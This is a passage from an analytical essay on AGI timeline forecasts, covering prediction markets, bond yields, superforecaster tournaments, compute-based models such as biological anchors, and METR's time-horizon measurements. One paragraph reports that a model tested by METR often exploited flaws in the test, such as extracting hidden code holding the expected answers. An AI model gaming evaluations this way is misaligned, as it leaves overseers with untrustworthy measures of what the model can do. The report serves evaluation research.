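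Disputes over the result add another risk. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. The outcome stands unless somebody challenges it in time, in which case holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the answer. ClearMarket notes that the AGI contract relies on several sources with no rule for breaking a tie. If an OpenAI executive told an interviewer that the company had "basically" built AGI, traders would be betting on how UMA holders would interpret the remark.

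Manifold avoids some of these problems by using play money, but this gives traders a weaker incentive to be right. In late 2025, The Information reported that Manifold's traders thought AGI was as likely to come before 2036 as after. Around April 2026, Manifold's copy of the Metaculus general question also gave 2036, about three years later than Metaculus itself. Part of that gap arises because Manifold reports an expected date, which is a mean, while Metaculus reports a median.

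### What interest rates imply

Long-term interest rates may also contain an implicit forecast of AGI. *AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, argues that people who expect transformative AI soon should save less, because it would either make them so much richer that they need savings less, or kill them before they could use their savings. Borrowers would then have to offer more to attract loans, so long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise before the AI arrives.

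The usual formula is

r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the expected growth of their consumption and σ is how willing they are to move consumption between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. A yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ, since it is another reason to prefer money now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also compared countries and found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. In early 2023 they judged long-term rates too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI within about 30 years.

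The size of the effect depends heavily on what AGI does to the economy. If lenders see an even chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% a year after four years, the interest rate on a ten-year loan should be about five percentage points higher than without that chance, using the same values of ρ and σ. An even chance of extinction within the ten years would add about seven points. But the 35 people who had answered a Metaculus question about growth five years after AGI gave a median of only 7.4% a year. A jump to that rate would add about one and a half points, which would be easy to miss among the other things that move interest rates.

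Real rates have risen since the argument appeared, but by far less than five points. The yield on ten-year US government bonds that protect against inflation rose from about 1.5% in early 2023 to a little under 2% in late 2025. Over the same period, the 30-year yield rose from about 1.5% to about 2.5%. The biggest recent move was in 2022, when the ten-year yield climbed from about −1% as the Federal Reserve raised rates to fight inflation. Government deficits also push real rates up, and so does borrowing to build data centers, even if the lenders expect AI to be only a profitable ordinary technology.

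So bond prices are strong evidence that investors do not widely expect AI to bring explosive growth or extinction within ten years. They are much weaker evidence against a date like Metaculus's 2030, since an AI could pass Metaculus's tests without transforming the economy. Investors may also be wrong, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish acknowledge. In that case, anyone who sees the mistake could bet on higher interest rates and profit once other investors change their minds, even before AGI arrives.

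I would still give this signal some weight because it does not come from AI forecasters. Pension funds, banks and governments trade these bonds for reasons that mostly have nothing to do with AI, and they lose a great deal of money when they misjudge the next decade. They are unlikely to have copied their view from Metaculus, but many of them may never have considered when AGI might arrive.

### Two groups of proven forecasters

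In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months, participants made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams. The organisers gave prizes for persuasive written reasoning. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, they scored long-range answers by "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for correctly predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

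The question about "advanced AI" combined parts of both Metaculus questions. It required a two-hour adversarial Turing test, wide knowledge, programming skill and *Montezuma's Revenge*, but no model car. When forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, Hadshar reports, the groups gave these answers:

| Group | People answering | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
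| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

Most of these "experts" specialised in something other than AI, such as nuclear weapons or biological risks. On the same day, Metaculus's forecast was 2028 for its easier question and 2040 for its harder one. The tournament's question was between these two in difficulty, so both groups' forecasts were much later than Metaculus's, and the superforecasters' was at least 20 years later.

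Four months of discussion did not bring everyone together. The superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI became less spread out, with a standard deviation 38% smaller at the end than at the start. Among the AI experts it grew by 35%. Teams that argued for early dates cited recent progress and the fact that people who had studied the question longest tended to expect AGI sooner. Those who argued for late dates doubted that making models bigger would be enough. (One team also raised the possibility that we live in a simulation in which nobody can build AGI.)

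The superforecasters' other answers make the 2060 date seem less reliable. In a survey after the tournament, which defined AGI differently, as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or have an equally profound effect, their median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%. About 26% of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance by then, yet 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. They also gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100, which is inconsistent because the longer period includes the shorter one. Putting some of their forecasts into the biological anchors model gives a different date, around 2080.

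Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with an outstanding record, expected AGI much sooner than the XPT superforecasters did. In September 2022, its members gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. In January 2023, according to Hadshar, they gave a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. (80,000 Hours puts the 2030 figure at about 28%.) In four months, they had gone from expecting AGI within 20 years to expecting it within eight, with nearly the same probability. Linear interpolation between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives a median of about 2042, some 18 years before the XPT superforecasters' median.

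The groups' definitions do not explain the gap. Samotsvety required an AI to pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% who could consult experts, which sounds at least as hard as the tournament's version. Timing explains part of the gap, because the XPT closed a month before ChatGPT came out and Samotsvety made its second forecast seven weeks after the release. But the groups already disagreed before ChatGPT, when the XPT superforecasters gave advanced AI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2047 and Samotsvety gave it a higher chance of arriving by 2042.

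The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the two groups of forecasters. Samotsvety's members had spent far more time on AI, and 80,000 Hours notes that the XPT superforecasters made predictions about training computation that soon proved wrong. These are reasons to give Samotsvety's forecast more weight. But people who already think AI is important are more likely to forecast it, so Samotsvety's members may have expected AGI soon even before they studied the evidence.

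Both groups earned their track records on short-range questions, so neither record can settle this. But superforecasters as a group no longer differ so much from experts. In the XPT, they expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. On LEAP's AGI question in 2026, which involved different people and a different definition, superforecasters expected AGI three years earlier than experts did.

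## What have models based on computing power said?

Models based on computing power show the whole calculation behind a date, which people rarely do in surveys or on forecasting platforms. Anyone can therefore find the assumption that makes the date early or late and change it. The best known model is biological anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. Later modellers borrowed most of its structure or replaced one part of it.

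Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI" rather than AGI. She meant AI that would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, according to *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”*, a guide to her model by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Her model estimates something narrower, which is the year when a developer could afford the computation to train a single system that would have that effect when running in many copies.

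### Six guesses at the requirement

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asked how much computation it took to "train" one. The answer depends on what counts as training. A child learns for a couple of decades, but evolution spent hundreds of millions of years producing a brain that could learn that way. She worked out six answers, the anchors, and gave each a weight:

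| Anchor | What the training run has to match | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network learning from tasks of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network learning from tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
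| Long horizon | A brain-like network learning from tasks of days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each computing about as fast as a nematode worm. Her first estimate for the lifetime anchor was about 10^27. She raised it because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency at the first attempt, and because such a low figure would have meant that some game-playing systems of the time had a substantial chance of already being transformative.

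Cotra gives most of the weight to the three "horizon" anchors, which use the speed of the brain to set the size of the network. Scaling laws, measured relationships between a network's size, its training data and its performance, then give the number of examples it needs. The remaining unknown is how long each example lasts. Someone training a network to predict the next word can tell within about a second whether a change helped, but for a network learning to run a research project, it might take months. In Cotra's medians, making the examples a thousand times longer raises the computing requirement about three-hundredfold, and she named the length of the examples as her largest source of uncertainty.

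### From a requirement to a year

All these figures are based on 2020 algorithms. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, up to a limit that differed by anchor. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two to two and a half years until it hit 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She based that ceiling on projects such as the Apollo programme.

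If these rates stay constant, the year in which affordable computation passes the requirement is

crossing year = 2025 + log(R ÷ C) ÷ log(g)

where R is the requirement, C is the effective compute of the largest run in 2025 and g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year.

For the medium-horizon anchor, R is 3 × 10^34. At Cotra's price of 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, $1 billion buys a run of 4 × 10^26 operations in 2025. If algorithms halve the requirement every three years, five years of progress since 2020 make that run equivalent to one about three times as large, or 1.3 × 10^27 operations. This is still too small by a factor of 24 million. Spending and computation per dollar each grow 1.32-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 1.26-fold, so effective computation grows 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, closing the gap takes about 22 years, which makes the crossing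 year 2047.

Now suppose that algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, and leave everything else alone. The crossing year becomes 2033. By comparison, cutting the requirement itself a thousandfold only moves the date from 2047 to 2038. The example is therefore much more sensitive to a modest-looking error in a growth rate than to a huge one in the estimate of what a brain's training is worth. Even the extreme anchors, which differ by a factor of ten trillion, cross in 2028 and 2066. (The second date is too early, because spending would reach its ceiling in the late 2040s and grow more slowly afterwards.)

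Cotra's full model does this for the whole range of requirements. It gives an 8% chance that the computation is affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she released the model in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux".

### Why Cotra moved to 2040

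In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%, from 15% two years before. Her list of reasons, roughly in order of importance, did not begin with new data about AI.

Cotra's top reason was that she now required less of the AI system. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker can. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough, since the automated researchers would soon build the rest. If human researchers needed ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, a field working ten times faster would need one year. The lower requirement also led her to put more weight on short horizons. She had expected long training tasks to be necessary mainly for teaching an AI to master unfamiliar skills quickly, and an AI that only has to write and test code may not need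 that ability. She added a case in which developers do little more than scale up a language model to about the size of a brain.

Two of her other reasons were corrections to the model. She had extended the trends in spending and research without allowing for commercial success to attract more money, or for AI to do some of the research. She had also underestimated how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, because she had used the price of an ageing chip, ignored the discounts that large companies get, and assumed that developers would leave more of each chip's capacity idle than they did. In the worked example above, a tenfold correction moves the date about three years earlier.

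Developments in AI since 2020 gave her weaker reasons. Deep learning had not stalled, but she had mostly expected that. Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She also made some smaller changes in the other direction. She now thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 was less likely, and a newer scaling law, from DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model, implied that a brain-sized network would need more training data than she had assumed.

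By Cotra's own ranking, much of the ten-year shift came from a change in her view of what AI would have to do. The 2050 and 2040 dates are therefore for slightly different events, and a chart that joins them with a line overstates how much she had learned about the speed of AI progress.

### The same model with other people's inputs

The XPT, the 2022 tournament for superforecasters and experts, included questions about hardware prices, spending and algorithms. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and kept her anchors and weights.

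| | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the computation is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median year | 2050 | About 2090 |

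The date moves by 40 years even though the comparison with brains stays the same. (The 2080 figure mentioned earlier comes from Hadshar's broader post on the tournament, but the model's output with these inputs is 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, which fits 2090 better.) The experts' inputs were closer to Cotra's but led to results similar to the superforecasters'. The two groups differed much only at the optimistic end of their ranges, where the experts' most aggressive inputs gave a 51% chance by 2050 and the superforecasters' gave 32%.

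The slow growth in spending made the most difference. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but that did not offset the slow spending growth, probably in part because her model limits the total gain from algorithms.

Some of these inputs were already wrong when the tournament closed. The superforecasters predicted that the largest training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had already spent around $50 million training GPT-4 by August 2022, two months before the superforecasters finished their predictions. One team admitted that five of its eight forecasters had used outdated hardware prices, and some had predicted future prices worse than those already available, as Hadshar documents.

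The superforecasters also did not believe the model, and 2090 was not their own forecast. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their direct forecast for very fast economic growth by then was only 3.8%. Their inputs do show how much the model's output depends on judgement.

### Three later models

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, left out almost all the evidence about AI in his 2021 report on "semi-informative priors." He considered what someone should expect if they knew only when AI research began, how much effort had gone into it, and that it had not yet succeeded.

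Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after n failed attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2). If each year from 1956, when the field began, to 2020 counts as one failure, there were 65 failures, so the chance for 2021 is 1 in 67 and the chance of success by the end of 2036 is about 20%. But the same rule would have given researchers an even chance of building AGI in 1956, so Davidson generalised it to allow a much lower chance for the first attempt. If that chance is 1 in 300, for example, the chance by the end of 2036 falls to about 4%. He also tried counting attempts by the amount of research or computation instead of by years, which raises the chance when those inputs are growing quickly.

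A weighted average of such versions puts the chance of AGI at 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, according to a review by Epoch AI. The median falls after 2100 because the calculation leaves out what AI can already do. The model is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a poor forecast until further evidence is added. Epoch AI's staff gave the model 28% of the weight among five models, compared with 50% for biological anchors. The weighted average of all five had a median of 2089.

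Davidson's second model, from 2023, keeps Cotra's comparison between required and affordable computation but lets AI speed up its own development. According to the abstract published by Open Philanthropy, his best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. In each step of the simulation, the size of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do. AI then takes over that share of research into chips and algorithms. Both improve faster, so the next training run has more effective compute and produces AI that can do a larger share of tasks. Investors also spend more as AI becomes more useful.

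With this loop, AI takes about three years to go from 20% of jobs to all of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. The median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than without the loop. But Davidson took his estimate of what AGI requires mostly from Cotra, so his model can't be used to check that part of hers.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, released in May 2023, estimates the computation required from scaling laws for language models instead of from the brain. These laws predict how closely an AI's text will match human text for a given amount of computation. The closer the match, the more text a judge has to read to tell the two apart. The modellers assume that an AI that could imitate something as long as a scientific paper without detection could also do the intellectual work behind one. They use the scaling laws to calculate how much computation such an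 imitation would need.

The default median in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model is 2036, with a 20% chance that transformative AI does not arrive before 2100. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, found that the superforecasters' inputs move the median to 2065 and the experts' to 2052. Spending was again the main cause of the later dates. Epoch AI extended the historical trend and assumed that spending would grow 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11%. Epoch AI presents 2036 as the result of extending trends, not as its staff's considered view.

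Imitation could be too strict a test, because an AI might do excellent research in a style immediately recognizable as an AI's. It could also be too lenient if much of a scientist's laboratory work is never written down.

### What the inputs turned out to be

By 2026, several years of data were available to check the 2020 inputs. The table shows yearly growth. The measured figures are Epoch AI's, as used in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) and in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten.

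| Input | Cotra's 2020 assumption | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 4× until 2025, then about 1.3× | About 2.5× |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3× | 1.35–1.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2–1.4× | About 3× |
| Effective compute, all combined | 2.1–2.5× after 2025 | 10.7–12× |

Cotra forecast spending well. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* reports that the cost of training runs grew about threefold a year between 2009 and 2022. If GPT-4 cost around $50 million in 2022 and costs then grew 2.5-fold to threefold a year, the largest run of 2025 would have cost roughly $0.8 billion to $1.4 billion, close to the $1 billion she forecast. She also left out a smaller factor, the increase in how long developers would train each system.

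Cotra's big mistake was about how fast algorithms improve, the input she said she had spent the least time on. Her main source, a study of image recognition, found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, with 44 times less computation, which meant that the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because large groups of researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark and nobody could yet aim at a transformative system. Her argument was sensible, but she should have assumed faster progress. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where plenty of inefficiency remains, than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

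In the worked example, using the 16-month figure without Cotra's adjustment would have moved the crossing year from 2047 to about 2040. Her adjustment therefore accounts for about half of the 14-year difference between her algorithmic assumption and the measured rate, and the choice of study accounts for the rest.

Astral Codex Ten says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, which is higher than the rate in the table. That seems to be a slip, since the blog gives the same figure for measured growth in physical computation alone. *Takeoff speeds update* gives 2.5-fold for Davidson's model, which agrees with the product of Cotra's inputs.

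*Takeoff speeds update* also reruns Davidson's model with two changes. The model originally put full automation of the economy at about 2040. Using measured growth in effective compute moves that date to late 2034. The other change lowers the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 operations to about 2 × 10^32. The lower figure assumes that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and it uses Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes about a millionfold increase in effective compute. The second change alone gives 2032, and both together give late 2028. Allowing for a slowdown in spending and a range of assumptions gives dates from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030.

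The first change rests on measurements. The second is less certain, because the 2.5% is an informed guess and the calculation applies a share of AI research tasks to the whole economy. These systems are best at coding, so the true share for the economy was probably lower and the requirement higher.

The measured growth also cannot continue indefinitely. The physical computation in the largest runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, but the total computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips has grown only about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. At those rates, the largest run's share of the world's chips roughly doubles each year. *Takeoff speeds update* forecasts that physical computation will keep growing at its current pace only until about 2030, when a leading company would have to spend close to $1 trillion on the next generation. These models imply that if AGI has not arrived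 by then, the chance of it arriving in any given year will start to fall.

### Is computation the right thing to measure?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, thought the comparison with brains gave forecasters almost no information. He also expected a new approach to invalidate the calculation before 2050, in a way that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could capture. Astral Codex Ten replies that this had not happened by 2026 and that the strange anchors hardly mattered. The high and low anchors roughly cancel, and a version of the model with only a brain-sized network and a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date.

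That defence implies that the biology contributes little to the forecast. If almost any requirement leads to a date within the same few decades, the date comes mostly from the growth rates. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued similarly at the time that the model was an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. He also criticised the thin evidence behind the algorithmic forecast, which turned out to be the input that mattered most.

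Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms but still found the model useful. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that if even high estimates of the computing power required become affordable this century, then transformative AI this century is a serious possibility, whatever the exact year. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* disputes even this, and doubts that the model should narrow anyone's uncertainty by much. The outcome so far favours the doubters on precision. Cotra treated each growth rate as a single number without a range, as the researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out, and her model gave only an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, which many forecasters now take seriously.

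A harder problem is that nobody can observe how much computation AGI needs until someone builds it, whereas spending and chip prices are on record. Later modellers have tried to infer the requirement from existing AI. Davidson's model can use the share of tasks already automated, the Direct Approach uses the quality of AI's text, and the AI Futures Project's model uses METR's time horizons, as its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes. These methods are an improvement because new data can correct them, but each assumes a relationship between some present measure and AGI, and that relationship is as hard to observe as the requirement itself.

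AI training has also changed since 2020. Cotra's scaling laws describe pretraining, in which a network learns to predict a large body of text. Much of the later improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and developers reward success, and from letting systems compute for longer before answering. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that GPT-5 probably did not have a much better pretrained network than its predecessors, which suggests that OpenAI saw better returns in reinforcement learning.

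Modellers can count such gains as algorithmic progress, and Astral Codex Ten considers them too small to matter in a calculation that spans twelve orders of magnitude. Counting them this way works for forecasting the date, but it stretches "effective compute" to cover almost anything that makes AI better, and such a broad quantity is hard to extrapolate with confidence. It also leaves out the cost of running the system. Cotra assumed that a developer that had trained a transformative system could run a great many copies. If a system reaches that level only by computing for hours on every problem, its developer may be able to afford to train it several years before it can afford to run that many copies.

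## What have trend extrapolations and scenarios said?

Trend extrapolations and scenarios build on tests of what current AI systems do, which can be observed, unlike the amount of computation AGI needs. The AI Futures Project uses both methods. It revised its forecasts four times between December 2025 and November 2026 and explained each change, which makes it easier to distinguish what the forecasters learned about AI from what they changed in their model.

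### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of this work relies on the time horizon, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a person anywhere from a second to more than a day. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system tries each task six times, and a program scores the results.

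METR next fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the AI's 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes k about 0.8. On that curve, it would still have a 13% chance of completing a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon.

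The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI spends on it. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each one. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

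Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. For models released since 2024, it was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 with the new ones. Recent progress was therefore faster than the long-run trend with either set of tasks, but some of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks.

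AI then began to exceed what the test could measure. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought this was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the test had few tasks that the model could not do. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

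Cheating made the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited flaws in the test, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. At four months per doubling, the gap between the lowest and highest equals at least 18 months of progress.

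*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, was published in November 2026 and uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. There was no sign of a slowdown by November, although a forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' computing power.

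### From a work-week to a work-year

Suppose that the best AI had a 50% horizon of 40 hours on November 20, 2026, when METR published the update. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, so a year is about 2,000. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). If each doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches a work-year after about 23 months, in October 2028. If each takes seven months, it does so after just over 39 months, in March 2030.

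The doubling time may itself shrink. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r) months.

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (r = 0.9), the horizon reaches a work-year after 18 months instead of 23, in May 2028. However many doublings there are, together they take less than 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, so on this assumption the horizon becomes infinite in March 2030.

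| Target | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | 4 months at first, then 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | February 2028 | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| One work-year | March 2030 | October 2028 | May 2028 |
| Ten work-years | February 2032 | November 2029 | December 2028 |

Forecasters call the growth in the last column "superexponential". The argument for it is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so if such an AI is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. But the data don't clearly show this. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an ordinary exponential fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. The doubling time has fallen since then, but over so short a period, a one-off switch to a faster exponential would look much the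 same as superexponential growth.

The target is at least as uncertain as the growth rate. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds about two and a half doublings, or ten months at the four-month rate, if the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons still holds. The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with the feedback a manager would normally give. METR's tasks at the time involved no conversation with a person, so they could not be used to find out. Most projects that last for months also require people to work together, whereas the test tasks are self-contained.

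No agreed horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder (AC) either. Until early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of the required horizon was three years at 80% reliability. He then lowered it to one year. His group has since said that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

### Problems with the measure

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR measured human completion times so poorly that we can learn almost nothing from the graph. METR based the original graph on about three successful human attempts per task in its main set, mostly by people from its employees' professional network. It paid these people by the hour, with bonuses for speed, and they lacked the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs. When METR tested some tasks from its own codebase, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders.

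If every human time is too long by the same factor, the trend's slope doesn't change, but the dates do. An error of 5 to 18 times would make every date in the four-month column about 9 to 17 months later. Witkin replies that the error probably isn't constant, because specialists may save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. In that case, the long tasks are shorter than they look, and the true horizon is growing more slowly than METR's.

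ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested part of this by including the uncertainty in the human times. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts made them 28% to 47% longer. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is good evidence that random errors do not produce the trend. ErnestScribbler could not tell from the data whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the error would vary with task length, which could change the slope. In the January 2026 collection, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the rest were estimates.

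A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans also doesn't always add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI systems passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 to 2025, so some of the acceleration in those years may come from measuring difficulty in human time rather than from faster improvement in the systems.

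The biggest doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train AI on work that a program can check, and METR's older tasks are nearly all of that kind.

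*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's graph were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed for comparable models, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months at the four-month rate. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

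He lists some objections to this, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the real tasks may be impossible. The second could matter a great deal, because if more than a fifth of the requests at every length have no solution, even an AI that solved all the others would have no 80% horizon. I think the comparison is a strong reason not to read METR's hours as hours of ordinary office work, but weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving.

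### *AI 2027* and its first model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding early in 2027 and speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans, arrives by the end of that year. The five co-authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then scrapped the finished draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 readers.

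The year 2027 was closer to the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely, than to their median, as many readers assumed. Like the invented forecaster Mara, they gave some probability to much later dates, which made their medians later than their modes. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", a milestone the story reaches early in 2027, was 2030.

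A timelines model published alongside AI 2027 extended METR's trend to the superhuman coder and gave medians of 2027 to 2028. Critics objected most to its assumption of superexponential growth, because it can produce an early date from almost any starting point. Suppose the best AI in the example above could manage only one-minute tasks in November 2026. With four-month doublings, it would reach a work-year in July 2032. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, it gets there in August 2029, only 15 months later than an AI that started with a horizon 2,400 times longer. When the assumption affects the date this much, present-day measurements can barely correct the forecast.

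GPT-5 looked like an early test of the *AI 2027* scenario. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the superexponential line on the scenario's graph reached a time horizon of four hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon at that reliability was 25 minutes in August. That month Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. Progress had therefore sped up, but without the large jumps he had thought possible, which could plausibly have brought the 50% horizon to eight hours by then.

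The comparison with the graph was less damaging than it looked, because an error in the graph made the forecast seem more aggressive than the model behind it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) admit their error in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. By early 2026, the 80% horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph they had shared, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the model, adjusted to the scenario's speed.

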